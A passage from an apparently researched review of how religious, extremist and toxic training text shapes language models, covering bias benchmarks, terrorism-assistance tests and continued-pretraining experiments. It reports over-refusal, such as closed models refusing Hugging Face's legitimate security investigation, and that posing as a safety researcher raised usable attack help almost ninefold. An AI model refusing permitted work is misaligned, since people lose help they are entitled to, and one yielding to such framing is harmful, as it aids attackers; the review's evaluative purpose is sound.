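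A model that treated two religions alike would encourage conversion from the first to the second as much as the reverse. None of the 20 models did this for every pair. On average they favoured Catholicism, the Bahá'í faith and Sikhism, and disfavoured Jehovah's Witnesses, atheism and agnosticism. The odds that a model would encourage someone to leave were 58% higher for the Jehovah's Witnesses than for the Catholic Church, and the odds that it would encourage someone to join were 67% lower. The models showed little average bias for or against Sunni and Shiite Islam. That doesn't contradict the GPT-3 results, because a model could give balanced advice about converting to Islam and still write violent stories about Muslims.

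The researchers then calculated how much of the variation in scores each factor accounted for.

| Factor | Share of variation |
|---|---|
| Religion the user would join | 17.9% |
| Religion the user would leave | 12.3% |
| Which model answered | 14.8% |
| Model's own pattern for religions joined | 12.5% |
| Model's own pattern for religions left | 8.6% |
| Everything else | 34.0% |

The two religions together account for 30.2%, which is the part of the pattern that the models share, such as their generally unfavourable treatment of the Jehovah's Witnesses. The 14.8% reflects how encouraging each model is overall. Anthropic's models tended to discourage conversion of any kind, and the rest tended to encourage it. The models' own patterns add up to 21.1% and reflect differences between them on particular religions. These differences are clearest for Buddhism, which Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude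 Sonnet 4.6 strongly favoured and Grok 4.20, GPT-5.4 and two Chinese models strongly disfavoured, so its average looks neutral.

Israelsen and colleagues avoid calling the differences in advice bias, because unequal advice can be fair. Some religions don't seek converts, and some are harder to leave than others. For example, when a Jewish user was considering joining the Jehovah's Witnesses, Claude Sonnet 4.6 raised the group's failed prophecies and the harms that former members report.

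The result for the Jehovah's Witnesses also suggests that including a lot of a religion's own writing in training data does not ensure that models treat the religion favourably. Their material was well represented in two of the web corpora described earlier. Current models have other training data, so this evidence is weak, but writing by critics and former members may matter more than the group's own publications.

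### Antisemitic and extremist requests

The Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, has published two tests of how models respond to hostile claims about Jews. The larger one, *Six Leading AI Models Show Varied Ability to Detect and Counter Antisemitism* (2026), covered ChatGPT, Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini, Grok and Llama in more than 25,000 chats. The chats took place between August and October 2025, according to JNS's *‘Early enough’ to stop artificial intelligence from having social media’s Jew-hatred problem*, so the models tested were older than those available now.

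The prompts fell into anti-Jewish, anti-Zionist and extremist groups. Claude did best overall. The models were generally better at rebutting old tropes, such as Jewish control of the media, than at answering anti-Zionist or extremist claims, and they had the most trouble with extremism. Adler reports in *You can’t always trust AI to detect and counter antisemitism and extremism* that the ADL treats anti-Zionist claims as antisemitic, and that its researchers sometimes replaced "Jews" with "Zionists" in the same accusation. A reader who defines antisemitism more narrowly would need to look at the three groups of prompts separately.

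ADL's *The Safety Divide* tested 17 open models, which anyone can download and run, on ten prompts. The prompts covered varied topics, including Holocaust denial, explosives, untraceable guns, and the addresses of synagogues and the gun shops nearest them. Each model answered each prompt ten times. Answers contained harmful content 68% of the time for the gun prompt, 44% for the synagogue prompt, and 14% for the Holocaust denial prompt. Of these three, the Holocaust denial prompt is the closest to justifying harm, though someone can deny a massacre without defending it.

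The ADL combined the results into a single guardrail score:

score = a × R + b × (1 − E) + (1 − a − b) × (1 − H)

R is the share of answers that are refusals, E is the share that get around a safety rule with a phrase such as "for educational purposes only", and H is the share with harmful content. The weights a and b varied by prompt. A model that refuses everything scores a perfect 1, while one that rebuts every antisemitic claim without refusing or producing harmful content can't score above 1 − a. One small OpenAI model scored 0.99 partly because it refused almost everything, and the ADL left it out of most of its results for that reason.

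The score also depended on an ADL program that detected harmful content by looking for keywords such as "murder", "weapon" and "racist", so a rebuttal that called a claim racist could count against the model. The ADL added human review but acknowledges that some answers may still be misclassified. This may have affected its comparison of two closed OpenAI models. GPT-5 scored 0.75, with harmful content in 26% of its answers, while the older GPT-4o scored 0.94, with harmful content in 0%. The ADL notes that OpenAI designed GPT-5 to give partial or high-level answers where GPT-4o would refuse, and that GPT-5 often discussed a trope within its answer. Some of the apparent decline could therefore come from a change in how OpenAI wanted its models to respond.

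### Requests to justify violence

The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's decisions about content, ran the most direct recent test of whether models will justify violence. Its study, reported in *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech* (2026), was mainly about criticism of governments. According to Fortune (2026), the Board put seven questions to 10 commercial models, including models from Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI, about governments that restrict speech and governments that permit it. Some prompts requested flyers or poems critical of a government, and others requested material that satirised or justified violence.

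The Oversight Board found that the models largely refused the violent requests for both kinds of government but were less even-handed about peaceful criticism. *Chilling Political Dissent* (Calvert, 2026) describes the main finding as censorship of criticism aimed at regimes that restrict expression.

The refusals are good evidence that commercial assistants rarely write a justification of violence when someone openly requests one. They are less useful for studying training data, because if almost every assistant refuses almost every time, two models with very different corpora will get nearly the same result. The category also combines requests to justify violence with requests to satirize it. Satire may condemn violence, so a model that refuses both may be reacting to the subject rather than judging whether the text defends harm.

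### Requests for help with an attack

Tech Against Terrorism, a British non-profit that works against terrorist activity online, has tested far more models. Its benchmark began with a pilot on 27 of them. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* describes the pilot as close to the easiest test possible, because each model received one question and no follow-up. Tech Against Terrorism (2026) launched the benchmark at the United Nations on 1 July, and a much larger second edition followed in October.

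Tech Against Terrorism's October results come from tests of 162 models, of which it ranked 134. Of those 134, 81 gave at least one complete answer, 51 gave some useful advice, and two, both from Anthropic, passed provisionally. Press reports give different figures that are consistent with these results. The National's *Test shows AI models likely to give advice for terrorist attacks* (2026) reports that all but two of 134 models gave useful information. CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* reports that three in five failed, which matches the 81 models that gave a complete answer (60% of 134). LBC's *'Nazi coach on call'* gives the number of models as 162, the total tested.

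Each model faced 627 requests, and according to CBS News, a single complete, specific answer about a mass-casualty subject was enough to fail it. If, for example, 300 of the requests were about such subjects, a model with only a one-in-500 chance of answering each one would still fail about 45% of the time. The number of failing models is therefore a poor measure of how often a typical model helps.

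When the user claimed to be a terrorist planning an atrocity, just under 2% of the models' answers were usable. When the user claimed to be a safety researcher, 16.9% were, The National reports. Changing the stated purpose raised the rate almost ninefold, with no change in the models' training data.

Most of the benchmark measures dangerous knowledge. According to Tech Against Terrorism, this part measures whether a model provides what the user requested, and a person might not be able to act on the answer. A few items, such as a request for a tribute to a named terrorist, come closer to testing whether a model will justify violence. A model could do badly overall because of its answers about weapons even if it refused every request for a tribute.

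When people remove a released model's safeguards, harmful answers return, which shows that safety training had left the underlying knowledge in place, as the GPT-3 experiments with names also suggested. This doesn't show where the knowledge came from, since a model can learn about explosives from chemistry books and about recruitment from research on terrorism without having read much propaganda. It also doesn't show that the model approves of violence, since a model that no longer refuses requests would presumably write a sermon against terrorism as readily as one in favour of it.

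Tech Against Terrorism recommends that developers filter hazardous knowledge and known terrorist content out of their training data. The benchmark does not test whether this works, because no model in it has a counterpart trained without that material. More refusals are also not always better. Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face, which hosts open models, told CBS News that advanced closed models refused to help the company investigate an attack on its own servers because they wrongly treated the work as an attack.

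### Which outcome each test measures

Few of these tests come close to measuring whether a model presents harm as right or deserved. The table sorts the tests by the five outcomes set out earlier, plus a category for religious advice.

| Test | What the researchers recorded | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Abid and colleagues | Violent words after the name of a religious group | Linking a group with violence |
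| Hemmatian and Varshney | Violent crimes by characters of different religions | Linking a group with violence |
| Israelsen and colleagues | Encouragement to join or leave a religion | Unequal advice, outside the five |
| ADL index of six models | Ability to detect and counter hostile claims | Mainly recognition and rebuttal, with some overlap with justification |
| ADL test of open models | Refusals and harmful content | A mixture of stereotypes, denial and dangerous knowledge |
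| Oversight Board | Refusals to satirise or justify violence | Justifying harm, combined with satire |
| Tech Against Terrorism | Usable help for a terrorist | Mainly dangerous knowledge |

GNET (2026), a research network on extremism and technology, notes that OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 lists extremism as a category of disallowed content, and that Anthropic's card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 lists it as a scenario for adversarial testing. Neither card defines the term. Digital Public Square's *Can AI Chatbots Safely Navigate Conversations Involving Radicalization to Violence?* describes a benchmark that the group is developing with the Christchurch Call Foundation to assess how chatbots behave in such conversations.

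### Why the differences can't be traced to pretraining

Suppose one company's assistant refuses 98% of requests to defend a massacre and another company's refuses 85%. The second company may have trained on more extremist text. It may also have used different example answers in post-training or a different system prompt (the hidden instructions that precede a conversation). Its model may be smaller, or it may lack a separate filter that blocks requests before they reach the model. Because these factors can all differ at once, the 13-point gap can't be attributed to any one of them.

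Web search also makes it harder to trace a model's answers to its pretraining data. Morgan Clark, who works on the ADL's tests, told Adler about a model that answered a prompt on the Holocaust by citing an antisemitic article from January 2026. The article is so recent that the model may well have found it online rather than learned it in pretraining. Clark also said that the ADL's research "doesn't answer why some models did better than others".

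Factors other than the corpus can have large effects. Hemmatian and Varshney's description suggests that OpenAI retrained GPT-3 without starting again from a new corpus. After this retraining, the rate of violent stories about Muslims fell from 66%, or perhaps 38% on Hemmatian and Varshney's stricter count, to 2.5%. In Tech Against Terrorism's benchmark, changing the stated purpose of a request changed the rate of usable answers almost ninefold. Differences of that size could easily hide the effect of a modest change in pretraining data, or be mistaken for it.

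The conversion study removed some of these complications by giving the models no system prompt, chat history or search tools. Differences between models account for about 36% of the variation in its scores. Israelsen and colleagues think this is too much to have come from pretraining data alone, so they suppose that post-training plays a crucial role. Their conclusion is plausible, especially for Anthropic's models, whose general reluctance to encourage conversion looks like a trained habit of caution. But the percentages can't establish it, because the eight developers also chose and filtered their own corpora, and differences between those corpora would contribute to the same 36%.

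The behaviour that the models share is no easier to explain. If models from eight developers all treat the Jehovah's Witnesses coolly, the cause could be the web text that most of them train on, similar post-training, or a reasonable response to the real hardships of joining and leaving.

If a developer releases both a base model and the assistant made from it, researchers can give both the same prompts and see what post-training changed. To isolate the effect of the pretraining corpus, they need controlled experiments, such as those that add known amounts of toxic text to the corpus.

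## Experiments that train models on scripture

Continued pretraining is a way to run such an experiment with scripture using little compute. Researchers train a copy of an existing pretrained model further on religious books and compare it with the original. They also need to train another copy for just as long on secular text, to show that the religious content caused a difference, rather than the extra training itself.

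Religious websites supplied only a small part of the pretraining dataset C4, but religious books can make up all the text a model sees during continued pretraining, the last phase of its training. A large effect from continued pretraining would therefore not show that ordinary amounts of scripture matter, although finding no effect would be reassuring.

The experiments below measured moral judgement, recognition of hate speech, refusals and word choice, but not how readily a model justifies harm.

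### The Moral Choice Machine

In *The Moral Choice Machine*, Jentzsch, Schramowski and colleagues (2019) looked for moral judgements in a sentence encoder, a program that turns each sentence into a list of numbers called an embedding. Sentences with similar meanings get similar embeddings. An embedding can be pictured as an arrow, and the cosine of the angle between two arrows measures how similar the sentences are. It is 1 when the arrows point the same way and 0 at right angles.

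To score murder, for example, the researchers embedded the question "Should I murder people?" and the answers "Yes, I should" and "No, I should not". The score for a question q with a positive answer a and a negative answer b is

bias(q, a, b) = cos(a, q) − cos(b, q)

If the cosine is 0.50 for "yes" and 0.55 for "no", the score is −0.05. A higher score means a more acceptable action. The researchers averaged the scores over ten forms of question, including "Is it okay to ...?" and "Is it polite to ...?". Actual scores are small, and the original encoder scored greeting a friend at 0.036 and killing people at −0.047.

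In a longer article also called *The Moral Choice Machine*, Schramowski, Turan and colleagues (2020) retrained the encoder on several collections of text and scored the same actions again. The encoder learned to predict the sentences before and after a given sentence. One collection combined four religious books (the Bible, the Quran, the Book of Mormon and a Buddhist text) with the constitutions of 193 countries. The others were Reuters news from three periods between 1987 and 2009, and digitised books from 1510 to 1899. The table gives the two highest-scoring and two lowest-scoring actions for four of the collections.

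| Collection | Highest scores | Lowest scores |
|---|---|---|
| Religious books and constitutions | Marry a rich woman (0.153), travel to Germany (0.138) | Be an evil person (0.029), go to sleep (0.025) |
| Books, 1510–1699 | Greet my guests (0.135), torture myself (0.127) | Eat meat (−0.077), eat animal products (−0.096) |
| Books, 1800–1899 | Be a good person (0.108), become a good parent (0.106) | Divorce my husband (−0.017), divorce my spouse (−0.024) |
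| News, 2008–2009 | Kill time (0.144), go to work (0.134) | Eat dirt (−0.041), divorce my wife (−0.053) |

Some of the changes make sense. Going to church scored −0.040 with the original encoder, among the 25 lowest actions, but ranked 11th from the top after retraining on the religious books and constitutions. The same retraining favoured trusting strangers, whereas retraining on the books and news favoured trusting friends but not strangers. Becoming a good parent ranked near the top after retraining on news from 1987 and 1996–97, but fell below going to work and to school with news from 2008–09.

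The scores for harmful actions are much harder to believe. Schramowski and colleagues write that the score for killing people was extremely negative in every collection, but this doesn't fit their own scores for the religious books and constitutions. The five lowest-scoring actions there were being moral, eating meat, being a bad person, being an evil person and going to sleep, and all five scored above zero. Killing people must therefore have scored at least as high as being moral.

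Adding positive words can also distort the method's scores. The original encoder scored harming people at −0.058, but harming "good, nice, friendly, positive, lovely, sweet and funny people" at 0.019. It rated eating animal products as worse than killing people. Three of the five highest-scoring actions for the religious books and constitutions, including travelling to Germany, never occur in that collection, so their scores must come from related passages or from the encoder's original training.

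Even with a better score, pooling the religious books with the constitutions would make it hard to tell which texts caused a change. The shift in favour of church presumably came from the religious books, but the shift towards trusting strangers could have come from scripture or from constitutional guarantees of equal rights. Schramowski and colleagues suggest a better experiment, in which researchers would add, remove or rearrange passages in a single corpus and see which judgements change.

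### GPT-2 and five religious canons

In *Measuring Spiritual Values and Biases of Large Language Models* (2025), Liu, Wu and colleagues at Emory University trained separate copies of GPT-2 Medium on the Bible, the Quran, the Buddhist Pali canon, the Hindu Vedas and the Tanakh, or Hebrew Bible. GPT-2 Medium is a small OpenAI model from 2019 that, unlike a sentence encoder, can generate text. The researchers then tested how well each copy recognised hate speech against six groups.

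GPT-2 doesn't reliably follow instructions, so the researchers put four worked examples in each prompt. A second model sorted GPT-2's output into "hate speech", "no hate speech" or "unclear". The researchers graded the results by F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged texts that are hateful) and recall (the share of hateful texts that the model flags). The table gives the scores in percent.

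| Extra training | Buddhists | Christians | Hindus | Muslims | Jews | Non-religious | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.4 | 36.9 | 36.3 | 53.3 | 54.5 | 37.9 | 53.3 |
| Bible | 38.9 | 43.7 | 41.0 | 61.8 | 64.4 | 43.4 | 62.4 |
| Quran | 36.1 | 38.3 | 37.5 | 56.3 | 58.3 | 40.8 | 56.9 |
| Pali canon | 36.4 | 38.0 | 37.7 | 54.2 | 55.1 | 39.4 | 54.4 |
| Vedas | 41.7 | 45.4 | 43.1 | 66.6 | 69.5 | 46.3 | 67.1 |
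| Tanakh | 36.3 | 46.2 | 36.9 | 60.0 | 60.2 | 44.0 | 59.9 |

Liu and colleagues found that training a model on each canon they tested raised all of its scores. They conclude that the spiritual content of religious texts can help models with tasks related to human welfare.

The pattern of gains gives little support to that explanation. If a canon's content helped, it would probably help most with hatred of its own religion. But training on the Quran raised the score for hatred of Muslims by only 3 points, while the Bible raised it by 9 and the Vedas by 13. The Vedas also raised the score more than the Pali canon did for Buddhists (7 points against 2) and more than the Tanakh did for Jews (15 against 6). Their gain for Jews was about twice their gain for Hindus. This looks more like a general change in how GPT-2 answered the question than like new knowledge of particular religions.

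Ancient scripture also seems unlikely to teach a model to recognise modern hate speech. Yoder, Ng and colleagues (2022), who built the dataset that the Emory researchers used, found in *How Hate Speech Varies by Target Identity* that the words most typical of hatred against a group often relate to stereotypes, past oppression and current social movements. Their classifiers often scored above 70% on hate speech against the group they were trained on and below 40% on hate speech against other groups. Yet training on the Vedas, which contain nothing about modern antisemitism, produced the largest gain in detecting it.

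Liu and colleagues didn't train a copy of the model on secular text for comparison, and novels, statutes or old newspapers might have raised the scores just as much. They also don't report the length of each canon or how long they trained on it, so the copy trained on the Vedas may have done best because it received more training.

### Testing the F1 scores

An F1 score also depends on how many of the test items are hateful. Suppose a detector answers "hate" every time. It catches every hateful text, so its recall is 1, and its precision equals the share of hateful texts, p. Its score is then

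F1 = 2 × p × 1 / (p + 1) = 2p / (1 + p)

If half the items are hateful, this useless detector scores 66.7%, almost the same as the copy trained on the Vedas. In that case the whole improvement could have come from GPT-2 answering "hate" more often. Liu and colleagues don't state what share of their items were hateful.

The source dataset allows an estimate of the share of hateful items. Yoder and colleagues adjusted their data so that 30% of the items were hateful, and the part they set aside for tests on religion has 21,376 items. Liu and colleagues used 21,053, which is close enough to suggest that they took this part and dropped 323 items, perhaps because the targets didn't match any of their groups. If so, between 28.9% and 30.5% of the items were hateful, depending on which they dropped, and a detector that labelled every item hateful would score between 45% and 47%. Even GPT-2 without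 extra training scored 53.3%, so all the models probably had some ability to recognise hate speech.

The improvement could still be an artefact, because training on the Vedas may only have made GPT-2 more likely to label texts as hateful. Suppose that 30% of texts are hateful and that a detector catches 39% of these, with 81% of its flags correct. Its F1 score is 53%. If it flags texts on weaker evidence, so that it catches 76% of the hateful ones but only 60% of its flags are correct, its F1 score rises to 67%. Under the standard statistical model of detection, this rise can occur with no change in the detector's ability to tell hateful texts from harmless ones. Separate figures for precision and recall would show whether this happened, but Liu and colleagues report only F1.

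Any training that made GPT-2's answers easier to classify could also have raised its score, if the original model often rambled and the researchers counted its "unclear" answers as misses.

The low scores for Buddhists and Hindus may also reflect the data more than the models. Yoder and colleagues found at least 900 hateful items each for Muslims (whom they grouped with Arabs), Jews and Christians, but not for Buddhists or Hindus. A detector of given ability gets a lower F1 score on groups where hateful items are rarer.

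Liu and colleagues also report evidence from released models. They gave 14 models a questionnaire that the Pew Research Center uses to sort Americans by religiosity, then tested six of them on hate speech. The four that gave more religious answers scored between 71% and 75%. The other two, Vicuna and Tulu 2, which Pew's scheme classed as "Religion Resisters", scored 9% and 56%.

These six models are weak evidence for a link because they differ in many other ways. Vicuna's result is probably due to a fault in how it answered. A score of 9% means that it detected only about one hateful text in twenty, so it must have answered "No" almost every time. LongChat, which is adapted from Vicuna, scored 72%, yet the two were only 8 points apart on a second questionnaire's 100-point scale from religious to atheist. Tulu 2 had the highest scores of the six for detecting hatred of Buddhists, Hindus and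 non-religious people.

Even if the improvement in detection is sound, it shows only that the model gained knowledge. A model that recognises hatred of Jews more reliably might be no less willing to write it. The study also used only scripture, not the sermons and commentary that are more common in web corpora. Neither Liu and colleagues nor Schramowski and colleagues trained a model on polemics against a religion, so their results don't show whether such texts would make a model more prejudiced.

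### From professed beliefs to refusals

In *Ethics-Based Refusals Without Ethics-Based Refusal Training* (2025), 1a3orn, a pseudonymous writer on LessWrong (a forum where many AI safety researchers post), tested whether a model that learns to state religious beliefs will also act on them by refusing requests that those beliefs condemn.

Catholicism was a useful choice because few chatbots refuse to praise contraception, so a model that refuses after training probably does so because of the beliefs the experimenter taught it. A refusal to help with murder would be weaker evidence. Web text now includes many conversations in which a chatbot refuses to help with murder or bombs, and a base model can learn those refusals in pretraining.

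1a3orn trained a 12-billion-parameter base model from Mistral on 6,000 questions and answers, mostly written by another model. In 45% of them, the assistant answered ordinary factual questions. In another 45%, it spoke as a believing Catholic, for example about why God created the world or whether abortion is always wrong, and never refused to answer. In the remaining 10%, it refused for reasons unrelated to morality, such as the question being gibberish or requiring live information.

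The trained model refused 80% of about 40 requests that a strict Catholic would object to, such as a request for arguments that abortion is good. It refused 8% of 40 requests that 1a3orn intended to be unrelated to Catholicism. One of those refusals was arguably correct, because the request was for reasons why common arguments against communism are false, and the Church has taught against communism.

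When 1a3orn left out the training examples of refusals about gibberish and live information, the refusal rate fell from 80% to 17%. The model usually gave users what they asked for, often without mentioning any Catholic belief. It only sometimes stated its disapproval as well. In one answer it called abortion wrong, listed three arguments in favour, and called it wrong again. The beliefs gave the model a reason to refuse, but it rarely did so unless its training included examples of refusing something.

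To test whether the model had been imitating the many Catholics in its pretraining data who decline to do things, 1a3orn invented a religion. Its followers, Gramenists, worship a God of grass and regard monoculture as evil, so they avoid single-grain bread and keep mixed lawns. The pretraining data could not have shown a Gramenist refusing anything. After training on 12,000 examples in the same proportions, the model refused about 60% of the requests that Gramenism condemns, including one for help planting a single-species lawn.

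When asked for a recipe for single-grain bread, which Gramenism forbids, the model gave one and praised it for honouring the divine unity of one grain. It had learned the religion's style and some of its vocabulary but had reversed the rule. A model that has learned a real doctrine imperfectly could make the same kind of error, for example by repeating the command in the Sword Verse without the exemptions around it.

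These results are preliminary, as 1a3orn says. Another language model judged whether each answer was a refusal. 1a3orn considers such judges not especially reliable, though the results matched a reading of examples by hand. With 40 questions, the 80% figure could easily be off by 10 or 15 points, but that is far too little to explain the drop to 17%. A more serious problem is that 1a3orn reports no run with the non-moral refusals and no religion, so it's unclear how many of the 40 objectionable requests the model would have refused anyway.

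The experiment is limited evidence about the effects of scripture in a pretraining corpus, because its procedure was closer to post-training. The model was trained on thousands of answers in which the assistant itself stated the beliefs, and those answers rarely contradicted one another. In pretraining, a model learns from what other people wrote, including many rival doctrines. The effect also depends on what the doctrine forbids. Catholic and Gramenist training both produced more refusals, but the same process might make a model more willing to help with violence if the doctrine made killing unbelievers a duty. 1a3orn didn't test such a doctrine.

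### Speech models trained on the New Testament

*Scaling Speech Technology to 1,000+ Languages* (Pratap, Tjandra and colleagues, 2023) describes the largest of these projects, Meta's Massively Multilingual Speech (MMS). The researchers matched about 45,000 hours of recorded New Testament readings to the written text in 1,107 languages, and used the paired data to train a system that transcribes speech. Earlier systems covered about a hundred languages.

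The researchers worried that a speech recognition system trained on the New Testament might output religious words that nobody had said. They couldn't find speakers of most of the languages, so they identified suspect words automatically, counting a word as biased if it was at least twice as frequent in the New Testament data as in Common Crawl. They then had the MMS system transcribe recordings of people reading Wikipedia articles, and compared its output with that of a system trained on other recordings of such readings.

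Across 51 languages, the share of biased words was on average 0.7 percentage points higher in the MMS output. Pratap and colleagues call this a slight bias.

The researchers acknowledge that their word lists were crude. The English list included "you", "that" and "they". Both systems wrote "Jesus" equally often, and neither wrote "Christ" or "Lord". A Mongolian speaker found that most of the suspect words in that language were ordinary vocabulary. In Persian, only the words for "Jesus" and for "spirit" or "ghost" were religious. The MMS system wrongly wrote these two words four times in the whole test set, and the comparison system never did. Part of the 0.7 points therefore comes from words unrelated to religion. The average could also hide a larger religious bias in a language whose speakers the researchers didn't consult.

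This result doesn't carry over to a chatbot, mainly because a speech recogniser has very little freedom in what it outputs. If a person clearly says "the river flooded the town", the sound determines almost every word, and a preference for biblical language can affect the output only where the recording is unclear. In the mixture formula, the recording is a context so specific that nearly every source would continue it the same way, so each source's weight hardly matters. A chatbot asked "Why did the river flood the town?" could answer with rainfall or with divine punishment, so the weight of religious text in its training could make a real difference to its answer.

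A text model for small languages would be a better test. Hutchinson describes a 2023 project that extended language models to 500 languages, partly by using religious texts. The researchers noted that their data was more religious than that of comparable work. In one of their tests, the model had to find matching sentences in different translations of the Bible. A good result on that test shows that the model can handle biblical language, but not whether it would use such language, or express a missionary's opinions, when a user asked about medicine or marriage.

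### What a bias test leaves out

Hutchinson argues that even if Meta's researchers had found no bias, their use of the New Testament would still raise ethical questions about where the data came from, why its makers produced it, and whether the affected communities had any say.

The source of training text can raise legal problems as well as moral ones. JW300, a dataset published in 2019, contains about 100,000 sentences in each of some 300 languages, copied from the Jehovah's Witnesses' website. Masakhane, an African volunteer project, used it to train translation systems until 2023, when lawyers advised that this breached copyright. Masakhane then asked the Jehovah's Witnesses for permission, but they declined.

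MMS also drew on recordings from Global Recordings Network, whose mission is to spread the Christian gospel. Hutchinson asks what such an organisation will do with the money if a developer buys its material. Missionary purpose also affects which languages have data. He cites the linguists Lise Dobrin and Jeff Good, who found that SIL International, a Bible translation organisation whose tools many academic linguists rely on, is least likely to work on the most endangered languages.

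Hutchinson's concern about communities is strongest for Indigenous peoples. He found that, of 88 research papers on language technology that mentioned the Bible, 48% dealt with at least one Indigenous language. In many of these communities, religion is part of storytelling, dance and marriage, and missionaries sometimes made schooling and health care conditional on conversion. The Kenyan legal scholar Makau Mutua describes the meeting of such cultures with missionary Christianity and Islam as cultural genocide. Hutchinson thinks this description fits some cases but may be too strong for others. Some communities have used Bible translations to keep their languages alive, and the Anindilyakwa people of northern Australia reinterpreted the missions' Christianity in their own way.

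Pratap and colleagues considered the ethics of their data, which Hutchinson says is rare. They consulted Christian ethicists, who concluded that most Christians would not regard the New Testament as too sacred for machine learning. The researchers noted that the same isn't true of every religious text, such as the Quran, because it was originally not supposed to be translated.

This consultation answered whether Christians would feel that the project had misused their scripture. It didn't cover non-Christian speakers of the 1,107 languages, some of whom may see the translation as a tool that outsiders used against their grandparents' religion. Hutchinson also criticises the bias analysis for lacking detail. He points out that the researchers had too few native speakers, so they had to identify biased words automatically and couldn't learn what else speakers might object to.

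The argument for using the translations is that without them there would often be no technology for a language at all. Pratap and colleagues note that many of the world's languages may disappear by the end of the century, and that their absence from speech technology may contribute to this. Hutchinson doesn't try to weigh such benefits against the harms. He asks researchers to check with speakers whether they need the technology, to talk to members of the religions concerned, and to state their own religious background when they work with religious data. A developer could do all of this and still train on the New Testament.

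## Experiments that add toxic and extremist forum text

Researchers have also trained models on toxic and extremist text, much of it from /pol/, the politics board of the anonymous forum 4chan. Many users there post racist, antisemitic, anti-Muslim and misogynist messages. A public dataset contains more than 134 million posts from the board, according to *Automated Trolling*, an account of one such experiment. The board mixes insults, jokes and conspiracy theories with open extremism, so its text differs a good deal from a formal tract that argues for killing.

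### GPT-4chan

In June 2022 Yannic Kilcher, an AI researcher and YouTuber, released GPT-4chan, a version of the openly available language model GPT-J that he had trained further on the /pol/ dataset. The Gradient (2022), an online AI magazine, reports that he also let bots running the model post on /pol/ as if they were people. They wrote more than 30,000 messages in a few days.

Offensive posts are normal on /pol/, so the model's responses to ordinary text are more informative. In *Decision to Post*, a discussion on the model's download page, KCramer describes trying it four times with harmless tweets and getting offensive text three times. One reply was a racial slur, and another turned a sentence about climate change into a conspiracy theory about Jews. Four tries is a very small sample, but the mixture formula would predict this result. Kilcher's extra training used a single source, so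 that source would have a large weight in the model's predictions after almost any opening.

Kilcher also pointed out that GPT-4chan slightly outscored GPT-3 and GPT-J on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions. The Gradient explains that all these models did worse than random guessing on the multiple-choice part of the test. Extra training on any text would therefore raise GPT-J's score if it made the model forget some misconceptions and answer more randomly.

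Hugging Face, which hosted the model, restricted access and then removed it, after more than 1,400 downloads. Kilcher did not train a comparison model for as long on a polite forum, so GPT-4chan is evidence only that a model can learn to write like /pol/. Developers instead have to decide whether to leave a modest amount of such text in a large corpus and rely on later training to control its effects.

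### Why toxic text might make a model easier to correct

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran a controlled experiment on that choice in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*. Because earlier evidence suggested that post-training tends to bypass a model's ability to write toxic text without erasing it, they reasoned that a model with a clearer internal concept of toxicity may be easier to restrain.

The argument depends on how models store concepts. A model turns the text it processes into long lists of numbers called activations, which can be pictured as points in a space with many dimensions. Many concepts seem to correspond to directions in this space, so that text becomes more toxic as its point moves along the toxicity direction. A model has more concepts than dimensions, so some directions must overlap, which researchers call superposition. Li and colleagues suppose that a concept that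 is rare in the training data shares its direction with unrelated, more common concepts. A model trained on little abusive text might, for example, store toxicity close to slang, so that suppressing toxicity would also damage the model's handling of slang.

They measure this overlap with a quantity they call entanglement. If v_i is the direction of concept i, written as an arrow of length 1, then

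E_i = max |v_i · v_j|, taken over all other concepts j

The product v_i · v_j is the cosine of the angle between the two arrows. An entanglement of 0 means a developer can change the concept without affecting any other, and 1 means its arrow lies on the same line as another concept's. The formula ignores the cosine's sign because arrows that point in opposite directions interfere as much as arrows that point in the same direction.

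For example, if the lines for three concepts are evenly spread in a plane, each is 60 degrees from the next and every concept has an entanglement of 0.5. If two of the lines are instead only 20 degrees apart and the third is 80 degrees from both, the third concept has an entanglement of 0.17 and the other two have 0.94. Pushing the activations 10 units along the third direction then shifts them by only 1.7 units along each of the others, while the same push along one of the two close directions shifts them by 9.4 units along the other.

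Li and colleagues first tested the idea on a toy model with four dimensions. They trained it on artificial sequences from three sources, each of which produced four distinct sequences, so the model had twelve features to store. In four dimensions, at least one of the twelve must have an entanglement of at least √(8/44), or 0.43. Well-represented features averaged about 0.8. The researchers varied the amount of data from one source and trained the model ten times on each mixture. When that source was rare, its features were more entangled than the rest, and the gap closed as they restored the missing data.

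The toy result supports the hypothesis, but its features were unrelated by design, while real concepts are often related. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) notes that toxicity and negative sentiment may be inherently entangled, because toxic text is usually negative. If so, adding more 4chan posts would not separate them. Superposition also hasn't been shown to cause the side effects seen in full-sized models. *SteeringSafety* (2025), which measured how changing one behaviour disturbs others, offers this explanation only as a "candidate hypothesis".

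### Training with and without 4chan

For the main experiment, Li and colleagues trained copies of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, from scratch. They used the same amount of C4 text for every copy so that none could do worse because it had less C4 in its training data. They then added 4chan text, from 0% to 25% in steps of five percentage points, and trained two copies on each mixture. The total training data ranged from 20.1 to 25.7 billion tokens.

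Li and colleagues treat C4 as almost free of toxic text. The audits found some hateful and extremist text in it, so the experiment compares data with a little toxic text to data with a lot. A 10% share of toxic text is also far higher than in an ordinary corpus, at about 200 times the estimated share of extremist or hateful documents in Dolma.

Adding 4chan text had little effect on the models' general ability. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, accuracy rose from 31.2% with no 4chan text to 32.8% at 20%, then fell to 31.4% at 25%. Random guessing would score 25%, so all the models did poorly. Average accuracy on eight other tests stayed at 51% or 52%. Models trained on more 4chan text were better at identifying toxic statements. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) similarly found that filtering out toxic text weakens this ability.

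The researchers looked for a clearer concept of toxicity with probes, simple classifiers that try to tell toxic from harmless text using only the activations in one part of the model. They fitted one to each of the 384 attention heads, the components that carry information between words, using 8,960 statements about minority groups from a dataset called ToxiGen. Probes on the model with 25% 4chan text were more accurate by about one percentage point on average. More of that model's heads also had highly accurate probes, which mattered more for what followed.

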